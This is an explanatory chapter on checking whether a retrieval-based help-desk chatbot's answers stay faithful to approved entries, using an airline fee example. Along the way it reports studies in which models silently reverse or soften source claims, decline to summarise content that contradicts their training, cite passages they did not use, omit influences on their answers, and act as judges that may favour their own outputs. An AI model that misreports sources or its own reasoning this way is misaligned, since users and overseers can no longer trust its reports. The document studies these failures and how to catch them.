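A model can also overstate a source's claims. In *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2025) first required every chatbot statement to restate their manual or follow from it logically, but the manual's informal language made that rule unworkable. They then allowed looser rewording. If the manual says that physical activity can help regulate mood, the chatbot may say that it could help someone manage symptoms of depression, but not that it can cure depression.

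A program can find a changed number or an invented refund by checking each claim in the answer against the entry. To find omissions, such as a lost exception, it has to check that every condition in the entry appears in the answer.

### When the source contradicts the model's training

On simple facts, current models nearly always follow the text they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and put one sentence with a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated that answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

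These rates fell when the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed the sentence 85.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 84.0% and DeepSeek V3 only 53.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly changed. For the third of questions with the best-known subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence only about 71% of the time.

A help desk could create this situation by accident. For example, the fallback might wrongly state early in a conversation that a change costs 50 euros, and a later search might find the entry that lists the price as 90. The earlier answer is still in the conversation history given to the model, so the model may repeat it. The airline could reduce this risk by removing unapproved answers from that history.

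Facts that change may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to follow a supplied text when the fact is disputed or changes over time. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from how often people had edited a subject's record in Wikidata, a public database, but those questions mostly concerned stable facts such as film directors, whereas an airline's fees can change.

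Models are much less likely to report a source's claim faithfully when it contradicts what they have learned about health and safety. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the main claim, which agreed with what models had learned in one version and contradicted it in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. When asked for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99% of the agreeing claims as written, but only 66.7% of the contradicting ones.

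The same model followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences 99.1% of the time, so the subject probably explains much of the difference. Zahraei and colleagues also had 19 versions of open models answer a question from each document in one sentence. On safety topics, including health misinformation and social bias, the models reported agreeing claims faithfully 30.6 percentage points more often than contradicting ones. The gap was 9.5 points on plain facts and mathematics, and 0.5 points on subjective questions. The scoring was also stricter than Jeripity Venkata's because it counted softened claims, such as "alleges" instead of "confirmed", as unfaithful.

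Models also differed in how they failed. On the contradicting safety documents, Claude declined to write a summary 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim without saying so 1.3% of the time. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim 46.9% of the time.

The contradicting claims in this study were false, and some were dangerous, so many developers would want a model to resist them. Approved entries should be true, but models can also misreport true claims. When Zahraei and colleagues told Claude to reason step by step before summarising, it reported only 42.4% of the agreeing claims as written. It often treated the documents as parody or thought experiments, including some whose claims were correct but surprising. A team whose store contains health advice, especially advice that has recently changed, should test whether its model reports that advice as written. An entry about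 a change fee is less likely to cause this problem.

### Telling the model to use only the source

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the model to answer only from the supplied text. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to answer "Based ONLY on the following document", they followed the document's false sentence practically every time. In Mohammadi's pilot, a similar instruction stopped nearly all attempts to fill gaps in a text.

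The instruction is less reliable when the model has been trained to resist the content. Zahraei and colleagues tested such an instruction on fifteen models. The share of contradicting claims that a model reported faithfully rose by a median of 8.8 percentage points, but it fell for five of the models. One of these, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported a claim accurately without the instruction and then added a separate disclaimer, which Zahraei and colleagues counted as faithful. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers by forbidding the model to add any knowledge, opinion or judgement, and Gemma's faithfulness on one group of safety topics fell by 26.3 points.

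If an entry appears to be wrong, a help desk could have the model report this to the staff in a separate message that the passenger never sees, while the answer still follows the entry. The staff would then also learn about some entries that really are out of date.

Instructing a model to use only the source mainly discourages it from adding information from its training. The instruction does little to prevent the model from dropping an exception or merging entries, because it can make both errors while using only approved text. Telling the model to include every condition may help, but the system still has to check that it did.

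### Keeping critical parts in the approved wording

Fees, deadlines and exceptions can stay in the staff's words while the model writes only the sentences around them. For the booking entry, the model might write a greeting, a marker that stands for the rule, and an offer of further help. A program then replaces the marker with the approved sentence. Because the model never writes that sentence, it cannot change the number or drop the exception. If the model leaves out the marker, the program rejects the draft.

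Asking the model to copy the approved sentence is a weaker safeguard. Zahraei and colleagues asked models to reproduce each document's conclusion almost word for word. This produced the smallest gap between agreeing and contradicting claims of any task for most of the open models, but the largest gap in the study, 45.4 percentage points, for Claude. If a model does the copying, a program should check that the approved sentence appears in the answer character for character.

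Quoting a rule exactly doesn't prevent errors in the text around it. The model could still open with "Good news, you can change for free!" and then give the correct rule, including its exception. A passenger in a hurry might read only the opening. The airline can reduce this risk by keeping the model's own text short and forbidding the model to answer the question in it.

### What a citation shows

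A system can also require a citation for every claim. This helps catch some invented claims. For example, if an answer invents a refund, the claim will either have no citation or cite an entry that doesn't mention a refund. A program can reject uncited claims and citations to entries that the search did not return. But citations don't reveal when an answer leaves out an exception, because there is no claim to check.

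A citation can also be correct even if the model did not use the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from its training and then attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization.

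They therefore hold that a citation reflects how the model reached its answer only if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced the statement. Most evaluations of citations test only whether the document supports the statement.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations, for post-rationalization. They took a short phrase that the model had cited in its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so a model that cites documents for their content has no reason to cite the altered one. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before.

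In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and compared the results with runs without planted text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still available.

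The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained further by rewarding correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan point out that this training never rewarded the model for citing the right passage.

They also acknowledge that once the planted words are in the passage, a model that cites it might be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. The test therefore does not prove that the answer came from training, but it does show that a model can cite a passage because it contains matching words, even when the passage does not support the claim.

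Asking the model what it relied on is not a reliable check either. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a suggested answer from the user, and required each model to end its answer by naming any information it had relied on. They also asked each question several times without the suggestion, to find out whether it had changed the model's answer. The models' reports scored between 0.50 and 0.66, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect model scores 1.

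Most of the models left out suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, credited 71% of the suggestions that had changed its answers, but also 65% of those that had not. Zhou and colleagues tested retrieved passages only on small open models, so the figures for the leading models may not apply to knowledge base entries. Training improved the small models considerably, with Qwen3 8B rising from 0.49 to 0.86 on user suggestions.

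The difference matters to the airline when an entry changes. Suppose the model learned the 90-euro fee from an old web page and cites the entry, which also lists 90 euros. The answer and the citation are both correct. When the fee in the entry rises to 120 euros, the model may still write 90 and cite the entry.

Airline staff can test for this by setting the fee to 97 euros in a copy of the store that passengers cannot reach, then asking the question again. If the answer is still 90, the model did not take the number from that entry. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar test with altered figures in tables. The models sometimes gave the real-world value instead of the one in the table, most persistently for the populations of countries. Giving them tools prevented most of these errors.

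### Checking the draft before the user sees it

Another safeguard is a second model or program that compares each draft with its source and can block or repair the draft. Waaler and colleagues built such a check for a GPT-4 chatbot that teaches people about schizophrenia. The chatbot's only source was a roughly 12,000-word manual for patients and carers, which the researchers had divided into 28 sections.

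Three language-model judges, each with its own instructions, examined every draft. One compared the draft with the section it cited, one looked for unsupported claims without a citation, and one checked that the chatbot kept to its role and did not act as a therapist. Waaler and colleagues had found that judges agreed with people more often when each had a narrow task. The three judges first ran on GPT-3.5, which was cheaper than GPT-4. If any of them objected, GPT-4 judges reviewed the draft and could accept it, issue a warning or reject it. Another model edited rejected drafts. The chatbot also received the criticism, so that it would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

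The researchers tested the check on conversations in which the chatbot had already begun to stray into advice on activism, social skills or diet. Another model generated the user's messages, which were meant to lead the chatbot further off topic. For each subject, the researchers ran three conversations of four questions with the check on and three with it off, which gave 36 responses in each condition. Three people scored every response from 0 to 4. With the check on, 29 of the 36 responses (81%) had an acceptable score of at least 3, compared with 3 (8%) with it off.

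The scoring gave full marks to responses that the manual supported, and also to responses that made an unsupported claim, admitted this and advised the user to verify it. The 81% therefore includes answers that openly went beyond the manual. Waaler and colleagues chose this rule because they found a ban on all unsupported statements too restrictive. For questions such as whether to stop taking medication, they suggest the chatbot should only repeat the source's advice. A help desk could treat fees and deadlines the same way.

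The test was also small, and the person who wrote the chatbot's instructions designed it. He had adjusted the judges on scenarios similar to those in the test. No patients took part. The results show that a check can correct a chatbot that strays, but the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. To look for false alarms, the researchers asked the chatbot ten ordinary questions about schizophrenia. The check objected to two of the answers, and most of the human raters agreed with both objections.

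A judge can share the weaknesses of the model it checks. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that what a model learned in training may bias its judgement of other models' answers. If the judge has also learned the other airline's seven-day rule, it may accept a draft that includes that rule. So the judge's instructions should tell it to check whether the entry supports the claim, not just whether the claim is right. They should also list the entry's conditions so that the judge checks the draft for each one.

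When a draft fails, repairing it produces a new draft, which can contain new errors and needs checking again. For a rewritten entry, it is simpler to discard the draft and send the approved entry word for word. The passenger gets a stiffer answer, but one that includes the exception. A draft written from the airline's other documents has no approved version to fall back on, so the system has to refuse to answer or hand the question to a person.

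### Comparing dates, amounts and names exactly

Some details, such as dates, can be checked without judging meaning because they either match the source or don't. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a check that compares such details exactly and measures similarity for ordinary prose. The check is part of HAIMEDA, a program that helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. Courts and insurers rely on these reports, so a wrong serial number can have legal consequences.

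The check first uses pattern matching to find the dates, numbers and identifiers in both the source and the draft. It stores each one in several formats so that it recognises 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. It then compares the two lists to find details in the draft that may be invented and details from the source that may be missing. To compare full statements, it combines five measures of similarity, based partly on shared words and partly on embeddings. It shows any discrepancies to the expert, who decides what to correct.

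Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part 100 times. They replaced details with wrong ones, inserted plausible false statements and removed important information.

| Type of content | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Full statements | 72% | 65% |

Exact comparison missed 17% of the invented details, even though the comparison itself is unambiguous. The results depend on how well the patterns cover the ways people write such details, because the program cannot compare a date it has not recognised. An airline can avoid part of this problem by storing each fee and time limit in its own field, so that the program has to find the details only in the draft.

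Missing statements were the hardest to detect because the draft contains no sentence to examine. The program has to infer an omission when nothing in the draft is similar enough to a statement in the source. Invented statements can also be very similar to true ones. For example, a standard phrase may suit the type of report but not the particular case.

These figures come from errors that the researchers deliberately introduced into one kind of report, and they exclude false alarms. Checking the statements in a chapter took 16.6 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a report but slow for a chat. In a small trial of three reports written with HAIMEDA and three without, the expert spent half as long writing with HAIMEDA but twice as long on the final review, and the total time fell by 30%.

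In the airline's case, an exact comparison would catch the change from 24 to 48 hours, but it could miss the lost exception if it doesn't count how often each value appears. The entry mentions "24 hours" twice, once for booking and once for departure, while an answer without the exception might mention it once. A program that only checks whether each value in the entry also appears in the answer would find nothing missing. It would also miss the error if the answer moved the 24 hours from booking to departure. The approved wording is the better safeguard here because it keeps each number attached to its condition.

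### When a long conversation changes the evidence

All these safeguards compare the answer with the text that the search returned. In a conversation, that text can get worse as the history grows. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, tested a system that answered questions from a European guideline on chronic heart disease. For each question, the system used the conversation so far to retrieve five passages from the guideline, then gave the passages and the conversation to GPT-5 mini to write the answer.

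The researchers tested conversation histories of several lengths, asking the same question 100 times at each length. The question was about medication to prevent blood clots after bypass surgery: which treatment patients should take for life, how strongly the guideline recommends it, and when doctors may add a second drug for a limited period. With no history, 5% of the answers contained something that the retrieved passages did not support. After ten earlier questions and answers on related topics, 40% did. With longer histories of up to 50 exchanges, the rate stayed between 37% and 44%.

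Jung and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the search. With no conversation history, the search found a passage on treatment after bypass surgery. After ten exchanges, it returned a passage about patients who had received stents and needed a different kind of medication. One answer then gave a grade of recommendation for adding a second drug after bypass surgery, but the retrieved text gave that grade to a different treatment.

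The jump from 5% to 40% is too large to be chance in this test, but it may not apply to other conversations. The researchers tested one question on one system with one simulated conversation, so the 100 repetitions only measure how much the answers varied in that setup. The conversation history also went to the model that wrote the answers, so it could have caused some of the errors without affecting the search.

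Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer was supported by comparing it only with the retrieved passages. A statement that was correct according to another part of the guideline would therefore count as unsupported. In the answer about the second drug, for example, GPT-5 also marked a grade as unsupported because the excerpt gave none, though the guideline may give it elsewhere. The 40% is the rate of unsupported answers. The rate of medically wrong answers could be lower, or it could be higher because an answer can match a passage about the wrong patients.

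As a remedy, Jung and colleagues propose searching with only the latest question and keeping the conversation separate from the retrieved documents. They also recommend checking each answer against the guideline, and its doses and grades against a structured database. They did not test these measures. Searching with only the latest question should stop earlier topics from influencing the results, and it is a sensible default for questions that make sense on their own. In a retrieval-first system, it would also keep old topics from causing false matches in the store.

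Searching with only the latest message works poorly for many follow-up questions because they are incomplete. If a passenger asks about changing tomorrow's flight and then writes, "And for my daughter?", the second message alone gives the search almost no useful information. For Marcel, Trienes and colleagues suggested rewriting such questions so that they make sense on their own. This one would become "What does it cost to change my daughter's flight tomorrow?" But the model that rewrites the question has to read the earlier messages, so it can bring back an old topic by mistake. The airline could limit this by rewriting only incomplete questions, using only the last exchange or two, and showing the passenger the rewritten question above the answer. To check whether the problem remains, it could ask a fixed set of questions at the start of a conversation and again after ten exchanges on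 other topics, then compare which entries the search returns.

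## Scoring whether an answer is supported by its source

A scorer is a program or model that checks whether a source supports an answer. The airline can use one to block unsupported drafts before passengers see them, or to compare two versions of its chatbot on thousands of stored answers. Scorers compare different things, so an answer that gets a nearly perfect score from one can fail another completely.

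Suppose the airline has extended its entry on late changes:

> Within 24 hours of departure, a change costs 90 euros. You can make it only at the airport desk, which accepts only cards. You need your passport and booking number.

A model rewrites this entry for a passenger and changes only the fee, to 60 euros. The answer makes five claims, about the fee, the place, the means of payment, the passport and the booking number. The entry supports every claim except the one about the fee. The table shows how the main methods would score the answer if the models they rely on made no mistakes.

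| Method | What it compares | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | The words in the answer and the entry | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 0.93 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of the words | Close to 1 |
| Share of supported claims | Each claim with the entry | 0.80 |
| Share of supported sentences | Each sentence with the entry | 0.67 |
| Strict verdict | The whole answer with the entry | 0 |

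### Counting shared words

Overlap measures compare the words of an answer with those of a reference text, here the entry. The two texts have 30 words each and share 29, so precision, recall and token F1 (the measure from the HybridRAG tests) are all 29/30, or 0.97.

A correct answer in different words scores much lower. The answer "With under a day to go, you have to change at the airport desk and pay 90 euros by card. Take your passport and booking number." has 26 words and shares 14 with the entry, so its F1 is 0.50.

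ROUGE is a family of similar measures developed for summaries. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest shared sequence. The wrong fee changes two of the entry's 29 pairs, "costs 90" and "90 euros", so ROUGE-2 is 27/29, or 0.93. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.97.

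BERTScore can match synonyms, so it would give the correct paraphrase a fairer score. But it relies on embeddings, which represent numbers poorly, so it does little to penalise the wrong fee.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well ROUGE identifies wrong answers to factual questions. Three people judged 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language model disagreed. They agreed with only 40% of the "wrong" labels from ROUGE-L, given to answers scoring below the common threshold of 0.3, and with 74% of those from the language model. The choice of answers probably makes ROUGE look worse than it would in ordinary use, but the study also found that repeating text could change an answer's ROUGE score without changing its facts.

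Overlap measures work best when the answer should copy the entry exactly, but in that case the character-by-character comparison described earlier is simpler and would catch the wrong fee.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A more informative method checks each claim separately. A language model first splits the answer into claims and rewrites them so that each makes sense on its own. For example, "You can make it only at the airport desk" is impossible to check without knowing what "it" is. The scorer then finds the relevant source text. If the answer is a rewritten entry, the source is the original entry. If the answer was written from long documents, a search has to pick out the passages closest to each claim. Finally, a model judges whether the source text supports each claim.

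| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Supported? |
|---|---|
| A flight change within 24 hours of departure costs 60 euros. | No |
| Passengers can change a flight within 24 hours of departure only at the airport desk. | Yes |
| The airport desk accepts only cards. | Yes |
| Passengers need their passport to make such a change. | Yes |
| Passengers need their booking number to make such a change. | Yes |

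The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, which is 4/5, or 0.8. Even with this fairly high score, the passenger will arrive at the desk expecting to pay 30 euros less than the real fee. A help desk should therefore be stricter and fail any answer with even one unsupported claim.

The same system can look very different depending on whether we average the share of supported claims or fail every answer that contains an unsupported claim. Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000 answers with five claims each, and 50 of the answers contain one unsupported claim. The average share of supported claims is 99%, but 5% of the answers fail.

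People who judge whole texts do not always score them by their least faithful sentence, even when the definition of faithfulness calls for it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence and compared the results with people's verdicts on the whole summaries. On two of four test sets, the human verdicts were closer to the average sentence score than to the lowest for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

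In one set, all five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported in 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful. An annotator reviewed 28 of these sentences and found that 22 were unsupported. A scorer trained to match such human labels may learn to pass an answer that is mostly correct but gives one wrong fee.

### From FActScore and Ragas to newer methods

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made claim-by-claim scoring popular. They asked language models for biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, because whole sentences were too coarse: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For a response y with a set of atomic facts A, the score is

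f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / |A|

where |A| is the number of facts. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answered. ChatGPT scored 58%, not counting the 14% of requests it declined.

The score assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well. A help desk often doesn't, since a wrong fee matters more than an unnecessary reminder to bring a passport, and an old entry may contradict a new one.

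Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, adapted the method to RAG by checking claims against the retrieved text instead of Wikipedia. They prompt a language model to split the answer into statements, then prompt it again to explain briefly whether the text supports each one and answer yes or no. Ragas matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more faithful 95% of the time, compared with 72% when the model rated each answer from 0 to 10. The test was fairly easy, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the source. Ragas's documentation still gives the same basic formula.

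Later research found several weaknesses in these methods and corrected some of them. One weakness is that claims can be true separately but misleading together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that mixed up two men named Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Wikipedia supported each fact for one Hanley or the other, so the biography received a FActScore of 100%. An airline answer that combined the price of one kind of change with the conditions of another would also pass if the scorer searched the whole store. The scorer should therefore check a rewritten answer only against the entry it came from, and that entry must also match the question.

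Splitting can also remove necessary context. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give the example of France's population of 64.5 million in 2026, which excludes the overseas departments. Splitting this into very small claims loses the date or the exclusion, but if it is kept as one large claim, any error fails the whole claim. TriQua stores a basic fact with its conditions attached and marks each part separately. If it stored the airline's 24-hour condition this way and treated the other four claims as simple facts, the answer would have six parts, five of them correct, and score 0.83. In a test on biographies, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two rival methods. The more detailed score helps locate an error, but the help desk should still fail the answer.

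A scorer also has to find all the claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares several splitting methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. With VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, 99% of the extracted claims followed from the answer, but they covered only 56% of its checkable details. Claimify, the paper's own method, also reached 99% and covered 88%. If a splitter misses the fee in the airline's answer, the remaining four claims give a perfect score.

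Claimify sets aside sentences whose meaning it cannot determine from the context, such as "They will update the policy next year" when nothing shows who "they" are. For a help desk, failing such a sentence would be safer, because the passenger won't know what it means.

There is no natural limit to how finely a method can split an answer into claims. If it treats the passport and booking number as one claim, the airline's answer scores 3/4 instead of 4/5. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

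Refusals cause a different problem because they make no claims about the subject, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that if faithfulness means only the absence of hallucinations, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. Ragas can instead mark refusals down. When Mohammadi ran it on 20 responses, it gave all of them less than full marks, including five that he considered clean. It had counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The airline can avoid both problems by leaving refusals out of the support score and counting them separately, which is easy if every refusal uses the same fixed text.

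### Entailment models and small trained checkers

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To score an answer, a program gives the model the source as the first text (the premise) and the answer as the second (the hypothesis). *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that this method takes little compute but can miss a hallucination that stays on the source's topic. A typical example is a wrong fee in an otherwise accurate answer. The paper also notes that early entailment models, trained on general data, worked poorly on summaries.

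SummaC (Laban et al., 2022) addressed the difference in length by comparing sentences instead of whole texts. Its simplest version scores each summary sentence against the source sentence that supports it best, then averages the scores. The airline's answer has three sentences. The entry supports the two about the desk and the documents but contradicts the one about the fee, so an ideal model would give an average of 0.67.

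Comparing single sentences fails when a claim depends on several of them. "You have to pay the 90 euros by card" follows from the entry only if the reader combines the sentence about the fee with the one about the desk. AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023), which was trained on several related tasks, compares each sentence of the answer with longer chunks of the source. In a short entry, one chunk can contain both sentences, but in a 50-page fare manual, the fee and the payment rule may be in different chunks.

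*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small models trained to check whether a source supports a claim. GPT-4 generated realistic examples of factual errors, including cases where a checker has to combine several sentences. A model with 770 million parameters learned from these examples to check every fact in a claim, and it matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a MiniCheck model scored higher than OpenAI's much larger o1 on seven of eleven datasets.

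Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, offers a similar checker called HHEM, which reads the source and the answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Vectara recommends accepting an answer as consistent at 0.5 or above. The open version has about 110 million parameters, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, which is small enough for a help desk to run it on every draft. Vectara argues that large language models are too slow and expensive for this, and that using one model to judge a similar one risks an "echo chamber". Vectara has a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern is reasonable. The two approaches can also be combined, and older Ragas documentation shows how to split an answer into claims with a language model and check them with HHEM.

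Staff can't tell what went wrong from a single score for the whole answer. Some newer small checkers therefore explain their verdicts. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before deciding. *FaithLens* (2025) rewarded a model during training for both correct verdicts and good explanations.

Trained checkers can do badly on text unlike their training material. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looks for factual errors in reviews of scientific papers. When the researchers replaced its usual checker with a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, its score fell from 63.0 to 54.0, where guessing scores 50. Help-desk answers are much closer to MiniCheck's training material than peer reviews are, but the airline should still test a checker on its own entries.

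### Language models as judges

A general language model can judge support without special training if its instructions define support in detail. Under Mohammadi's instructions, the judge accepts a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, but not a statement that strengthens the source, for example by turning "may" into "will". It ignores advice unless the advice states a fact. Any factual addition counts as unsupported, even if it is true or hedged, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on your fare" still counts as a claim about fares.

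In *Grounding Probes* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418 when asked directly whether answers stayed within their sources, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers attribute this to using one prompt that they had not adapted to the model. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of models reading the answers scored much higher, between 0.879 and 0.894. This method requires access to those internal states, and each classifier is specific to one model.

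Examples may also help the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, which gives its judge examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. The airline could give its judge a few rewritten entries that its staff have accepted or rejected.

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, even with good instructions, LLM judges sometimes rely on their own knowledge over the reference. Other researchers have found that judges can favour longer answers, their own model's writing, or, when comparing two answers, the one in a particular position.

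The choice of judge can change which system appears better. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers that Mohammadi had collected without telling the models to stay within the text, it rated 54% of the question parts as handled correctly in its own answers and 44% in Llama 3.1 8B's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers and gave Haiku 30% and Llama 32%. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it also scored Llama's higher than Sonnet did, so the experiment cannot separate self-preference from general leniency.

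Ragas scores vary for the same reason. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared a Ragas scorer using GPT-5.1 with a separate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, on 220 answers. The two reached the same verdict on 78% of them when scores from the midpoint up counted as faithful. The paper therefore reports differences between systems rather than treating the scores as absolute measurements. A team that does the same must also keep the judge fixed, or rescore the old answers whenever the judge changes.

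Using several judges can reduce dependence on one model, but the results depend on how their verdicts are combined. In the schizophrenia chatbot described earlier, an objection from any of three judges triggered a further review, which favours catching errors over avoiding false alarms. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) takes the opposite approach, counting evidence against a claim only if two models from different companies agree.

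GauntletScore also saves some computation by running two faster models on every claim first. It skips a slower general model when both classify the claim as supported by the source with high confidence. The two models settled 20% of the test claims on their own, and 98.7% of those decisions were correct. The other 80% still needed the third model, so the saving was modest.

### The most accurate scorers in late 2026

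In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, instead of writing text. By mid-November, they held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact, a public test of how well models judge whether documents support claims. The score is the average of the percentage of supported claims that a model accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing would score 50. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with 79.45, and models from Cloudflare, Perplexity, TypeSafe and Liquid AI scored between 78.5 and 79.0. GauntletScore, which uses two decision models and a general language model, scored 79.51.

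The top scores are too close to identify a best scorer. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, estimate that its score is uncertain by about a point in either direction. On a sample of about a tenth of the claims, GauntletScore's general language model scored 79.63 alone, compared with 80.00 for the full system.

Across the whole test, GauntletScore accepted 82% of the supported claims and caught 77% of the unsupported ones. One of its decision models, used alone, accepted 89% but caught only 67%. The two differ more in the kinds of error they make than in their total errors. A help desk that can replace a rejected draft with the approved entry should usually prefer the stricter scorer, because if it wrongly rejects a draft, the passenger only gets a less personal answer.

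GauntletScore's clearest advantage was on long news articles with summaries of several sentences. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while the decision model caught 21. The extra errors it caught were mostly single wrong details, such as a changed time or quantity, which checking one sentence at a time often exposed. The airline's wrong fee is this kind of error. GauntletScore did worse on claims from Wikipedia, accepting 71% of the supported ones, while the decision model accepted 88%. It often rejected a fair paraphrase, or rejected a claim over a trivial missing detail.

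Its separate number check also wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. A number check at the airline could make similar mistakes if, for example, it did not recognise that "a day" and "24 hours" mean the same thing.

### Borderline claims

A source can support a claim without stating it. If changes are possible only at the airport desk, passengers cannot make them on the website. Everyday knowledge can also connect a source to a claim. For example, a reader can infer that a desk accepting only cards won't take coins. A sensible rule for a help desk is that the judge may use everyday knowledge to interpret the entry, but not to supply facts about the airline. The table applies this rule to the entry on late changes.

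| Statement in the answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You can't do this on our website." | Supported | The entry allows changes only at the desk. |
| "The desk won't take coins." | Supported | Everybody knows that coins are not cards. |
| "Changing two tickets costs 180 euros." | Unsupported | The fee might apply to the whole booking. |
| "You can pay with any credit card." | Unsupported | The desk might refuse some cards. |
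| "The desk opens at 4 a.m." | Unsupported | This is true, but the entry doesn't mention opening hours. |
| "Try to arrive early." | Not a claim | This is advice and states no fact about the airline. |

A blanket rule on arithmetic would not work, because the calculation in the statement about two tickets would be safe if the entry gave the fee as "90 euros per ticket". The judge's instructions should include examples of both safe and unsafe calculations.

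Statements slightly stronger than their source are particularly hard to judge. Mohammadi and his judges often disagreed about them, and on rereading he sometimes preferred the judge's verdict to his own. The checker in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) also sometimes treats a cautious statement and a certain one as equivalent because they are about the same thing. At the airline, the scorer could miss the change from "the desk may refund the fee if you are ill" to "the desk refunds the fee if you are ill".

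A statement should fail if the source does not support it, even if it is true, but staff can look up the statements that fail most often. If passengers regularly ask when the desk opens, the best remedy is to add the hours to the entry.

### Finding what an answer leaves out

Suppose the model writes only, "Within 24 hours of departure, a change costs 90 euros." The entry supports this one claim, so the answer scores 1/1. Yet a passenger who reads it may spend the last hours before the flight trying to make the change online. Leaving out a doubtful statement can even raise a score based on the answer's claims, because it removes a possible error.

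To find omissions, a scorer has to split the entry, not the answer, into facts. The short answer gives one of the entry's five facts, so it covers 1/5 of the entry. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes a variant that turns the facts into questions. For example, "Where can I make the change?" can be answered from the entry ("the airport desk") but not from the short answer.

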